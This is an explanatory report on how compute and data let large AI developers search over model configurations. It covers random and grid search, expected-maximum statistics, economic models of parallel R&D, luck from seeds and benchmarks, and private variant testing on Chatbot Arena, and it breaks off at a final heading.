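# Search Budgets in AI Development: How Compute and Data Help the Largest Developers Find Better Models, and Whether the Lead Compounds

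## What model search is and who does it

Model search means training, or partly training, many candidate AI models to choose a good configuration for the one a developer plans to release. One long, expensive training run produces a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude. Before starting it, the developer must decide how large the model should be, how its parts should connect, what text it should train on and how strongly it should adjust in response to that text. Developers settle most of these questions by experiment, and a company with more chips, electricity and staff time can run more experiments.

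### Training, and what comes before it

A model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are random at the start of training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model goes through trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) of text, predicting each token from the ones before it. The loss measures how far off the predictions are, and an update rule shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In post-training, the developer trains the same model on worked examples and scored tasks, reinforcing whatever led to successful attempts. Beam, a model for coding and reasoning, went through 23.8 trillion tokens of pretraining and more than 100 million scored attempts at tasks, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

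Training finds a model's parameters, and the developer chooses everything else in advance. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) sorts these choices into architecture (the layout of the function), data, task and learning rule. A hyperparameter is a setting that the developer fixes before training. The best-known example is the learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the parameters. A configuration is one complete set of choices for a model, covering architecture, training settings and data mixture. Beam's final configuration had 52 layers of computation, a peak learning rate of about 0.00076, and a pretraining mixture of roughly 35 percent English web pages, 35 percent code and 24 percent scientific and technical text, along with many smaller choices. A trial consists of training one candidate configuration, in full or in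 part, and scoring the result.

Nobody can yet calculate which configuration will turn out best. Simon and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of the training process, even though researchers can record every parameter and update. Architecture, data and learning rule interact nonlinearly, so the effect of one choice depends on the others. Ten settings with three options each make 59,049 configurations. Simon and colleagues hope that theory will greatly reduce the need for hyperparameter tuning, but they write that engineers still discover training methods "largely through trial and error".

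Plausible reasoning about training data can also be wrong. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), Hugging Face's account of building the 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3, reports that scientific papers often fail to produce a stronger model and can make a small one worse, though one would expect them to be excellent training text. Its explanation is that the papers are narrow and specialized in style, while models learn best from varied, general text.

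*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how far prediction can replace training runs. For each of 682 real runs, forecasters received the first fifth of the run's curve, along with its configuration, a description and excerpts of the code, and had to predict the rest. On a scale where 0 means no better than repeating the last visible value and 1 means a perfect forecast, the best language model scored 0.66 on smooth loss curves and 0.43 on the noisier reward curves of reinforcement learning, the kind of post-training that uses scored attempts. No method reliably identified in advance the runs that would fail. Knowledge of how runs differed sometimes helped. In one set of 36 pairs of runs, where a code change took effect only after the visible part, two of the strongest models ranked every pair correctly from a description of the change. A good forecaster can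 therefore reduce the compute a developer uses on trials, but these forecasters all started from the first fifth of a run, which still had to be trained.

### One project, from first trials to final run

Suppose a developer wants to pretrain a model with 10 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. It would start from a published design that works, called the baseline, and look for changes that improve it. Hugging Face points out that Meta started Llama 3 from Llama 2, and that the makers of Kimi K2 started from the architecture of DeepSeek-V3.

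Testing each change at full size would take as much compute as training the model itself, so the developer runs smaller tests. Pretraining takes about six operations per parameter per token, a standard approximation that *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) also uses. If the developer cuts the parameters and the tokens in the same proportion, as Reflection AI did, the compute falls with the square of the size. A run with one twentieth of the parameters and tokens, or 500 million parameters and 750 billion tokens, then needs one four-hundredth of the compute. A hundred trials at that size take a quarter of the compute of the full pretraining run.

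Each trial changes one thing, because a developer that changes several at once cannot tell which of them mattered. To score its trials, Reflection AI trained its baseline at several sizes and fitted a curve relating compute to loss. When a changed configuration reached some loss, the team used the curve to estimate how much compute the baseline would have needed to reach the same loss, then divided that by the compute the trial had used. A ratio of 1.2 means the baseline would have needed 20 percent more compute. The team treated differences of 5 percent or less as noise.

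The same stage is the time to tune hyperparameters, and small models need a surprising amount of tuning. Lourie and colleagues, who work at Meta and New York University, trained models of 4 million to 34 million parameters to find out how many configurations they had to try at each size to see the relation between size and loss. They saw no pattern with 4 configurations, a rough one with 64, and an accurate one only with 256. Larger models were less sensitive to the choice of hyperparameters. The share of randomly drawn configurations that landed close to the best achievable loss rose from 7.9 percent at 4 million parameters to 28.1 percent at 134 million. These results support searching widely on small models, where each run takes little compute, and adjusting only lightly on large ones. However, Lourie and colleagues held the training data fixed and expect that research on data will need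 other techniques. Reflection AI also tested data mixtures in its small trials and learned little from models below 500 million parameters, so the imaginary developer is already working near that lower limit.

Medium-sized test runs come next. The developer trains the changes that worked together in one model at a quarter of the final size, 2.5 billion parameters on 3.75 trillion tokens, which takes a sixteenth of the full calculation. This tests whether the separate gains add up and whether they hold at a larger size. Some gains will not. In Hugging Face's experience, a change that hurts a small model is safe to discard, while one that helps a small model still needs a longer or larger test. Reflection AI periodically bundled many proposals and trained the next size up, and if the result matched the projection, the bundle became the new baseline. The largest developers take the same step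 at their own scale. *GPT-4.5*, Lockwood's page of annotated excerpts from a conversation among OpenAI staff, quotes them on "a number of very large de-risking runs" for that model.

After five medium runs, the developer stops making changes and launches the final training run, which covers pretraining through post-training and produces the released model. Reflection AI's pretraining used 6,144 chips for just under four weeks. Unexpected problems still occur during the final run. Hugging Face, for example, had to restart its main run after a trillion tokens.

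Counting pretraining alone, the hundred small trials and five medium ones use about 56 percent as much compute as the main run. The proportions were similar in Hugging Face's real project. More than 100 experiments, a restart and some debugging took 161,280 chip-hours, compared with 276,480 for the main run. Frontier developers use a much larger share of their compute for experiments.

### Counting compute

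Compute is the amount of calculation used. Its basic unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal places. By the six-operations rule the imaginary model's pretraining takes 6 × 10 billion × 15 trillion, or 9 × 10²³ FLOP. Engineers planning a run more often count chip-hours, one chip working for one hour, and finance departments count dollars. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, give the formula that connects the three:

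cost in dollars = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's advertised speed that the job achieves, and Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 percent for pretraining. Nvidia's H800 has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At 25 percent utilization and a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the imaginary pretraining run needs about a million chip-hours and costs about $2 million, while one of the small trials needs about 2,500 chip-hours and costs about $5,000.

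The units do not convert into one another at a fixed rate. Experiments keep chips less busy than a final run does, because chips wait between jobs and some jobs crash, so a dollar spent on experiments usually buys fewer FLOP than a dollar spent on final training. Analysts compare whole fleets in H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) defines as the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a fleet's on-paper speed in 8-bit arithmetic.

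A developer divides its compute among three uses. The first is experiments, synthetic data and models that never ship, the second is final training runs, and the third is serving customers, or inference. Published figures usually combine the first two, and this report calls the total research compute. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI's final runs took only about a tenth of its research compute in 2024. The search budget is what a developer can put into trials. Trials and inference compete for the same chips, but inference also brings in revenue that pays for more of them.

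### Who has a large search budget

A hyperscale developer is a model developer that uses billions of dollars of compute a year, whether it owns the data centers or mostly rents them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total compute that five of them use, for inference as well as research.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Source of the chips |
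|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rents, chiefly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | A share of Google's fleet |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rents, chiefly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | A share of Meta's fleet, plus some rented capacity |
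| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Mostly SpaceX's own data centers in Memphis |

The amount of compute a company owns does not determine its search budget. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, roughly 5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts DeepMind's share at somewhat under half of Google's total, since Google also rents chips to outside customers and runs search, advertising and video on them. Meta also uses its chips both to train models and to choose posts and advertisements. OpenAI owned almost none of its hardware but may still have used more compute than any other developer, though the uncertainty range for its estimate overlaps heavily with DeepMind's.

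A developer may even rent data center capacity from a competitor. SpaceX, which owns the developer of the Grok models, agreed in May 2026 to rent capacity in its Colossus data centers to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, according to SpaceX's stock-listing filing (quoted in Willison 2026). Either side may end the agreement on 90 days' notice, a risk that developers with their own data centers don't face. When Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, OpenAI cannot switch those chips to experiments, which is one reason Epoch AI leaves them out of OpenAI's total.

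### Two questions about a larger budget

A developer with a larger search budget can try more configurations, and so may find a better model. Later tries may add less, though, because a developer that has already found a good configuration has less left to find.

The other question is whether the resulting lead persists, shrinks or compounds. Suppose a rival's best model trails the leader's by six months. If it still trails by six months a year later, the lead has persisted. A lead compounds only when the gap itself makes the gap grow. In the simplest version, the gap changes each year by *k* times its size at the start of that year. If *k* is 0.5, a six-month gap grows to nine months after one year and 13.5 months after two. If *k* is zero, the gap stays at six months, and if *k* is minus 0.5, it shrinks to three months after one year and 1.5 months after two.

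A lead compounds only if it helps the developer search for the next model. A better model might earn more revenue to pay for more trials, do some of the research itself, or attract users whose data improve the next model. A widening gap alone doesn't show compounding. If a rich parent company triples its laboratory's budget out of advertising profits, the laboratory may pull further ahead, but not because of its earlier lead.

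Copying and cheaper hardware can narrow the largest developers' lead. Denain and Wu reason that a follower who learns from the frontier what works could match the result for a fraction of the original cost, and should then need fewer experiments for each final run. To check this, they compared two smaller Chinese developers with OpenAI. MiniMax devoted a larger share of its research compute to final runs than OpenAI did, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's, and they call the evidence inconclusive. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that developers with the most compute can copy too, particularly from rivals that publish their models.

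## How the best result improves with more trials

The simplest way to search is to train randomly chosen configurations and keep the best one. Developers use more sophisticated methods, but random search is a good starting point for measuring how much a larger budget helps because the effect of extra trials can be calculated exactly.

### The expected maximum

Suppose each trial's score is an independent draw from the same distribution, and let F(x) be the share of configurations that score x or less. The best of n trials scores x or less only if all n do, which has probability F(x)ⁿ. If 90 percent of configurations score 80 or less, a single trial has a 10 percent chance of beating 80. With ten trials, the chance that at least one beats 80 is about 65 percent, because 0.9¹⁰ is about 0.35.

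The expected maximum, E(n), is the average score of the best of n trials. A developer does not know F in advance, but it can estimate E(n) from trials it has already run. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, derived the formula:

E(n) ≈ sum over all observed scores v of: v × [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ]

Here P(V ≤ v) is the share of finished trials that scored v or less, and P(V < v) is the share that scored less than v. The bracket is the probability that v is the best of n draws. If five trials scored 60, 62, 63, 65 and 70, the brackets for n = 2 are 1/25, 3/25, 5/25, 7/25 and 9/25, so the expected best of two trials is 65.8, compared with an average of 64 for one. For n = 5 it is 68.2. The estimate cannot exceed 70, the best score so far, so the curve flattens out whether or not better configurations exist. For that reason, Dodge and colleagues make no claim about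 budgets larger than the one the researchers spent.

They used the formula to show that the better of two methods can depend on the budget. On a task of judging the sentiment of film reviews, they ran 50 random trials each of logistic regression, a simple statistical method, and a small neural network. Logistic regression had the higher expected score with fewer than 10 trials, and the neural network overtook it with more. They also compared three ways of feeding word representations into a classifier. The simplest did best with under two hours of compute, a more elaborate one did best with between about six hours and a day, and the one that needed the most training did best at ten days. So a small firm that copies a large firm's method but lacks its tuning budget may do worse than it would with a simpler method.

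### Random search and grid search

The same reasoning gives the number of random trials a developer needs to find a good configuration. One trial misses the top 5 percent of configurations with probability 0.95, and n trials all miss it with probability 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5 percent at n = 59. Fifty-nine trials therefore give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one configuration in the top 5 percent, however many settings are being tuned. Rarer targets take proportionally more trials, 299 for the top 1 percent and 2,995 for the top 0.1 percent.

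This guarantee covers only rank, so if every configuration in the chosen range is poor, the top 5 percent are poor too. A more useful target is a configuration with a loss close to the best achievable. Given the shares of such configurations that Lourie and colleagues measured, a 95 percent chance of finding one takes 37 random trials for their 4-million-parameter models and 10 for their 134-million-parameter models.

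Grid search, the older alternative to random search, tries every combination of a few values for each setting. *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra and Bengio, 2012) explains why it does worse, using an example with two settings of which only one matters. A three-by-three grid uses nine trials but tests only three values of the important setting, because it repeats each value three times with different values of the other. Nine random trials test nine different values of the important setting.

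Their experiments suggest that this situation is common. They trained small neural networks with seven settings on eight image-classification tasks, and only one to four of the settings made much difference on each task. The learning rate always mattered, but the other important settings varied by task, so nobody could have designed the right grid beforehand. Eight random trials matched or beat earlier grid searches that averaged 100 trials.

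Bergstra and Bengio then widened the search to include several ways of preprocessing the data, many of which made the models worse. Random search needed 32 trials to beat the grid consistently, but with 64 or more it found better models than the narrower search had. A larger budget lets a developer try settings that are worse on average but occasionally much better.

Bousquet, Gelly and colleagues (2017) proved a general version of the argument in *Critical Hyper-Parameters*. They measured how far the best configuration can lie from the nearest one tried, counting only the settings that matter. If m of the d settings matter, that distance shrinks with the number of trials n in proportion to n^(−1/m) for random search and n^(−1/d) for a grid. When two of ten settings matter, halving the distance takes 4 times as many random trials but 1,024 times as many grid trials.

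Random points can also clump together and leave part of the range untested. Bousquet and colleagues recommend sequences of points that spread out evenly. In their tests on language and image models, these sequences found good settings with far fewer runs than random search. In an earlier simulated search for a hidden target, Bergstra and Bengio found that one such sequence gained only a few percentage points over random search.

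### Three tails

A configuration's rank does not reveal how much better it is than the average one. That depends on the upper tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly high scores become rare. The table gives the expected best score for three tails, in standard deviations above the average trial. (A standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely scores spread.)

| Trials | Normal tail | Exponential tail | Power-law tail (exponent 3) |
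|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.93 | 1.67 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 4.19 | 5.53 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 6.49 | 13.9 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 8.79 | 32.0 |

The values in the normal column have no exact formula, but a computer can calculate them. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) gives code for the expected distance between the highest and lowest of n normal draws. Because the bell curve is symmetric, the expected maximum is half that distance. For large n, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* approximates the expected maximum as (0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴, where ln is the natural logarithm. This approximation holds for up to 100 million draws.

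*Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones 2023) uses a result that explains why the three columns differ. After n independent draws from any distribution, the chance that the next one beats the record is about 1/n, with some random variation. The best score so far is therefore roughly the level z that only one configuration in n exceeds. To find how much a larger budget improves the best score, we can set the share of configurations above z equal to 1/n and solve for z.

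With a normal tail, the share above z falls roughly as e^(−z²/2), so z is about √(2 ln n). Nobel (2023), in *Gaussian Extreme Values*, gives this expression, times the standard deviation, as an upper bound on the expected maximum at every n. A firm with k times as many trials gets a best score that is higher by about

ln k ÷ √(2 ln n)

standard deviations, where n is the smaller firm's number of trials. This gap shrinks as both firms grow. A tenfold advantage is worth 0.73 standard deviations when the smaller firm runs 100 trials, 0.61 when it runs 1,000, and about 0.43 when it runs a million.

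With an exponential tail, the share of trials scoring above z falls as e^(−z), and the best score from n trials grows as ln n. Running ten times as many trials therefore raises the best score by ln 10, or 2.3 standard deviations, however many trials the smaller search runs. With a power-law tail of exponent 3, the share above z falls as 1/z³ and the best score grows as the cube root of n. Ten times the trials then multiply the best score by about 2.15, so the gap grows from 8.4 standard deviations between 100 and 1,000 trials to 18 between 1,000 and 10,000.

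Some scores also have a ceiling, as accuracy does at 100 percent. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected best of n trials is n/(n + 1), which is 0.91 after 10 trials and 0.99 after 100. Under a ceiling like this, a larger budget soon gives almost no advantage.

The choice of units also matters, because if a score has a power-law tail, its logarithm has an exponential one. If the compute ratios that Reflection AI uses to score its trials had a power-law tail, a tenfold larger budget would give a constant percentage advantage in compute. As budgets grew, the gap would widen in the ratio itself but stay the same in its logarithm.

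In the published experiments on hyperparameters, the best result seems to approach a ceiling as trials increase, rather than continuing to improve as it would if the results had a heavy tail. On Bergstra and Bengio's easiest task, 4 or 8 random trials often did as well as far larger searches, although on the hardest tasks the result still varied a good deal after 16 or 32. Lourie and colleagues found a large share of good configurations in their bigger models, which also suggests a ceiling. But these experiments tuned the settings of a fixed design. Results from new architectures and new data sources may have a heavier tail, and if so, a large search budget would help most there.

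### When to stop

Because each trial adds less than the one before, a firm should stop when one more trial costs more than it adds. Let V be the value to the firm of a one-standard-deviation improvement, counted in trials. The firm chooses n to maximize V × E(n) − n. With normal scores, one more trial adds about 1/(n√(2 ln n)) standard deviations, so the best number of trials satisfies

n = V ÷ √(2 ln n)

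Suppose an improvement of one standard deviation is worth the cost of 1,000 trials to a small firm and 100,000 to a large one, because the large firm has a hundred times as many customers. The small firm then runs about 300 trials and the large firm about 22,000. (The exact curve gives trial counts 5 to 10 percent higher.) Their best models score about 2.9 and 4.05 standard deviations above average, so the large firm runs roughly 75 times as many trials but is only about 1.2 standard deviations ahead.

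Both firms have spent sensibly. The extra 1.2 standard deviations take the large firm about 22,000 more trials and are worth about 117,000 trials to it. The same improvement would also take the small firm about 22,000 more trials, but it would be worth only 1,200 trials to that firm. A large developer can therefore rationally outspend a small one many times over for a modest difference in quality, so heavy spending on search is weak evidence of a large lead. Cheaper trials have the same effect as more customers, since both raise V.

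This conclusion depends heavily on the tail being normal. With an exponential tail, the best number of trials is about V, so the firms run 1,000 and 100,000 trials and their best results end up 4.6 standard deviations apart. With the power-law tail in the table, they run about 12,000 and 12 million trials, and the gap exceeds 300 standard deviations.

A real developer has to decide whether to stop without knowing the distribution. Navon and Bronstein (2022), in *Random Search Hyper-Parameter Tuning*, set out to estimate the gain from one more random trial using the scores so far. For normal scores with average μ, standard deviation σ, density f and a best score so far of α, the expected gain is

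(μ − α) × (1 − F(α)) + σ² × f(α)

When the best score so far is two standard deviations above average, another trial raises it by 0.0085 standard deviations on average. At three standard deviations, another trial raises it by only 0.0004. For the small firm with V = 1,000, the expected gain is worth 8.5 times the cost of the trial at two standard deviations and 0.4 times the cost at three, so the firm should continue at two and stop at three. The large firm should continue even at three, because its expected gain there is worth 38 times the cost of the trial.

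Navon and Bronstein also give an estimate that assumes nothing about the distribution's shape, using the share of past trials below each score, much as Dodge and colleagues do. They prove that after k trials its error is very likely at most 6√(ln k / k), on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1. This bound is too loose to help much, since it allows an error of 1.3 after 100 trials, more than the whole scale, and 0.18 after 10,000. The estimate also gives no weight to scores above the best one so far, so it cannot be used to tell whether a much better configuration exists.

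### The same problem in economics

"The Economics of Information" (1961), by the economist George Stigler, analyzes the same problem for a shopper who asks one seller after another for a price. Each extra inquiry lowers the expected best price by less than the last, and the shopper should stop when the expected saving is no longer worth the effort of asking. People should search longer for expensive things, for the same reason that the large firm runs more trials. Stigler's worked example spreads prices evenly over a range, so there is a lowest possible price and the distribution has no tail.

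Richard Nelson, at the RAND Corporation, applied the idea to research projects in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959). He concluded that the US Air Force should run competing projects side by side when it wants a large technical advance, is unsure which approach is best, and can build prototypes cheaply compared with the whole system. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) retells an example from Nelson's 1961 article on the subject. A prototype fighter aircraft costs $10 million and takes 20 months. With probability 0.4 the design is good, and finishing it costs another $50 million and takes another 20 months. Otherwise, finishing it costs $100 million and takes 50 months.

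With one prototype, the expected total is $90 million and 58 months. With two, it falls to $88 million and 50.8 months, because the chance of a good design rises from 40 to 64 percent. If each month of delay costs $1 million, three prototypes are best. The best number is this small because there are only two possible outcomes, so another prototype adds nothing once a good design turns up.

Scherer points out that Nelson compared only prototypes built at the same time. Building up to three prototypes one after another and stopping at the first good one costs $80.4 million on average but takes 65.7 months. In Scherer's own calculations, where each trial had a 1 percent chance of success, splitting the trials into two rounds was much more profitable than running them all at once, but a third or fourth round added little.

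Scherer also simulated payoffs from a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the payoff is normal and the tail is heavier than an exponential one. The average payoff was $7,032, but across 40 simulations the largest single payoff ranged from $58,010 to more than $1 million. With costs of $4,000 or less per trial, profit kept rising up to 100 trials, the most he tried. But he added up the payoffs of all the trials, so a developer that releases only its best model would gain less from later trials.

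Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, extended the argument from single projects to a whole economy. US research employment had grown sixfold in four decades, yet patent counts and productivity growth had stayed roughly constant. In his model, researchers draw new techniques from a fixed distribution, and only a technique that beats the current best earns a patent. As the best technique improves, it becomes harder to beat, so producing patents at the same rate takes more and more researchers.

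For productivity to grow at a constant rate, each patent must bring the same average percentage improvement. Kortum (1994) showed in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* that this happens only if the distribution of draws has a power-law tail. If the number of draws grows by 4.5 percent a year and the tail exponent is 3, productivity grows by 1.5 percent a year.

Jones showed how thinner tails can produce steady growth. He treats ideas as recipes that combine ingredients, so N ingredients give 2ᴺ possible recipes. With an exponential tail, the best recipe improves in proportion to the logarithm of the number of recipes, and therefore in proportion to N. If N grows at a steady percentage rate, so does productivity. A normal tail also gives steady growth, at half the rate.

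Kortum's model implies a constant flow of valuable new ideas, and he pointed as evidence to domestic US patent applications, which had shown little trend since the 1920s. Jones instead expects the flow to rise exponentially, and cites large increases in patents, breakthrough patents and academic publications.

Model search also combines ingredients, since 20 optional changes to a baseline make more than a million configurations. But in Jones's model, researchers who evaluate a new ingredient learn the value of every recipe containing it, whereas a developer has to pay to train each configuration it tests. A developer can learn nearly as much from each trial only when the gains from separate changes add up, in which case 20 trials are enough to choose among the million configurations. Reflection AI uses bundled runs to check whether the gains add up.

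### When researchers learn from earlier trials

All these models assume independent draws from a fixed distribution, and a real research group violates both parts of that assumption, with opposite effects.

Trials in one laboratory tend to resemble each other because the same people choose them and start from the same baseline. This resemblance usually lowers the expected maximum, and it can't raise it above Nobel's bound of √(2 ln n) standard deviations, which holds even when draws are not independent. If every pair of normal scores has a correlation of 0.5, the expected maximum is multiplied by √0.5, so the best of 100 trials averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean instead of 2.51, about the same as the best of 16 independent trials. Scherer warns of the same loss when a single organization launches many parallel projects but favors certain technical approaches. By this reasoning,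 ten laboratories with different habits may together find a better model than one laboratory with ten times the budget of each.

Developers of any size can use early results to choose later trials, so later draws come from a better distribution than earlier ones. Bergstra and Bengio saw this in deep belief networks, an early kind of deep neural network, which had 32 settings to tune. Purely random search did worse than a careful mix of manual and grid search by human experts on two of seven tasks, matched it on four and beat it on one. Bergstra and colleagues had already judged random search unreliable for these networks in *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (2011). Their two sequential methods, which used the results so far to choose the next configuration, found significantly better settings on the hardest tasks than any reported before.

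The best result can improve much more when developers learn from earlier trials. A thousand normal trials drawn all at once give an expected best of 3.24 standard deviations above average. Suppose the developer instead runs ten rounds of 100, and each round draws new configurations around the best one found so far, with the same spread as before. Each round then adds an expected 2.51 standard deviations, for a total of about 25. A developer with ten times the budget could run 1,000 trials per round and gain 3.24 each time, so its lead would grow by 0.73 standard deviations per round for as long as its budget stayed ten times larger.

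In practice, ten rounds of 100 trials will add less than 25 standard deviations. Small changes to a configuration that is already good are more likely to hurt than to help, so the average of a new round falls below the previous best, and the spread narrows as the search approaches any limit the design has. Part of any winning score is also luck, which does not carry over to the next round. Kortum left learning out of his model to keep it simple, but suggested that research successes might create general knowledge that shifts the distribution for everyone who searches later. Jones keeps the distribution fixed but lets new ideas become ingredients for later ones, so nobody can draw the idea for the smartphone before the telephone and the semiconductor exist.

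## When the winning model is partly lucky

A trial's score is an imperfect measure of a configuration's quality. A test may happen to contain questions that suit one model, and a training run may start from a fortunate set of random numbers. A developer that picks the highest of many scores therefore tends to pick a configuration that was lucky as well as good, so its score overstates its quality.

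### Splitting the gain into quality and luck

Suppose each configuration's score is its true quality plus noise, and that quality and noise are independent and normally distributed across configurations, with standard deviations s and e. The variances add, so the scores have standard deviation √(s² + e²). If M(n) is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, the best of n scores is on average √(s² + e²) × M(n) above the mean.

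Quality supplies s²/(s² + e²) of the variance in the scores, and with normal distributions it supplies the same share of the winner's lead over the average trial. Noise supplies the rest. Hence:

true gain of the winner = s² ÷ √(s² + e²) × M(n)

overstatement = e² ÷ √(s² + e²) × M(n)

With s = e = 1 and 100 trials, M(n) is 2.51. The winning score is 3.55 above the average, but the winner's true quality is only 1.77 above it, which a search without noise would achieve in 16 trials. If every configuration were equally good (s = 0), the best of 100 scores would still be 2.51 above the average, even though the winner would be no better than the rest.

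The overstatement is a case of the "optimizer's curse", a term that *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) traces to Smith and Winkler in 2006. The same paper works out what happens when a developer tests one change at a time and keeps whatever seems to help. If a change lowers quality by e, one standard deviation of the measurement noise, luck will make it look like an improvement about 16 percent of the time. In those cases the measurement is too high by 1.53e on average, so the developer records a gain of about half of e and adopts a harmful change. Reflection AI's practice of ignoring differences of 5 percent or less protects against this but misses some small real gains.

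Under these assumptions, more trials add quality and luck in a fixed ratio. Other distributions of quality change the ratio. If quality has a ceiling, as the published hyperparameter experiments suggest, a long search eventually chooses among configurations that are about equally good, and further trials raise the score mostly through luck. If quality has a heavy tail and the noise does not, a configuration with a very high score is probably exceptional.

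### Luck in the training run

A random seed is the number that starts a computer's random-number generator. It determines a model's initial parameters and usually the order of its training examples, so two runs of one configuration with different seeds produce different models. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, measured the effect by training the same small classifier with 10,000 different seeds, for 30 seconds each, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes.

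Across 10,000 seeds, accuracy averaged 90.02 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. The worst seed reached 89.01 percent and the best 90.83. Picard notes that computer-vision researchers commonly accept a gap that large, 1.82 points, as grounds for publication. The best seed was 3.5 standard deviations above the average, close to the 3.85 that a normal distribution predicts for 10,000 draws. So the best accuracy rises with the number of seeds tried in much the same way as it rises with the number of configurations tried.

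When Picard trained 500 seeds for twice as long, average accuracy rose to 90.70 percent, but the standard deviation stayed at 0.20. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, the best of 50 seeds beat the worst by about 0.4 points. Those runs all started from the same pretrained network, so they probably understate the effect of the seed. However, the CIFAR-10 networks were only about as accurate as the best of 2016, and Picard expected better models to vary less.

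A developer that releases the winning model itself keeps any real advantage a lucky seed gave it, and Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, recommends tuning the seed like any other hyperparameter. But a developer that runs small trials to choose a configuration must then train a much larger model from scratch, and the luck of the small run does not carry over. Bethard also reviewed 85 papers on language processing and found risky uses of seeds in more than half, such as fixing a single seed to make results replicable.

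### Luck in the test

A test with few tasks also produces noise, because another set of tasks of the same kind would have ranked the models differently. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated this effect on 14 public benchmarks in *SOTA or Luck?*. They drew random sets of tasks from each benchmark, ranked the models again on each set, and measured how much higher the new winner scored on that set than on the full benchmark. After rescaling for the number of tasks, they found that the top scores were 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points too high, with the largest error on a benchmark with 50 tasks and the smallest on one with 988.

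On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, two entries tied for first place at 79.2 percent, and Xu and colleagues attribute 0.9 points of that to luck. The top score there rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of the increases were smaller than 0.9 points. To check their correction for luck, Xu and colleagues picked winners using half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. The winners' scores were too high by 2.38 points on average before the correction and off by 0.73 after it.

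### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of a search on a public test concerns Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. A user types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one, and a statistical model converts the votes into scores. A 50-point lead means users prefer the higher-ranked model about 57 percent of the time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that some developers tested many unreleased variants on the Arena under code names and published only the score of the one they released. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models in the ranking. They collected 5,864 matchups between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. They counted 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google, 7 from Amazon and none from academic laboratories.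 Another 16 Meta variants appeared only on the Arena's separate ranking for image tasks. The conference version adds that the developer with 27 variants then released one model, which took second place. The count is approximate because models can misidentify themselves. The period also covered the weeks before Meta released Llama 4, so other developers may have tested more at other times.

To estimate the benefit of private testing, Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants with an average score of 1,200. The best of 20 scored about 50 points higher than a single variant. They also ran a real test, in which two identical copies of one Cohere model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 points or more, so a 17-point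 gap between identical copies is ordinary noise. The 38-point gap is harder to explain by noise alone, but a single pair is little evidence.

Arena, the company that runs the ranking, replied that the simulated gain depended on the spread between variants, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated that testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes each inflates the winner's score by about 11 points, and that the inflation fades as new users vote. It argued that any larger gain must come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is good.

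The two sides are mostly measuring different things. Singh and colleagues put the noise in a score after 3,000 votes at 6.3 points. If 50 variants were identical, the best would score about 14 points too high, close to Arena's figure. If their true scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, an example value from Singh and colleagues, the best score would be about 47 points above average, of which 43 would be real and 4 luck. Singh and colleagues call the whole gain bias. Most of it would last, however many people voted, because Arena users really would prefer the chosen variant. The gain would still be unfair to a developer that submitted one variant while its rival chose among 50.

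Variants of one model resemble each other, so they need a smaller statistical correction than the same number of independent models. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated that the correction for 27 related variants is the same as for 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar the variants are. On a different ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard, they found that 391 of 394 gaps between neighboring models were too small to be statistically reliable, even before accounting for private testing.

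### The value of the votes

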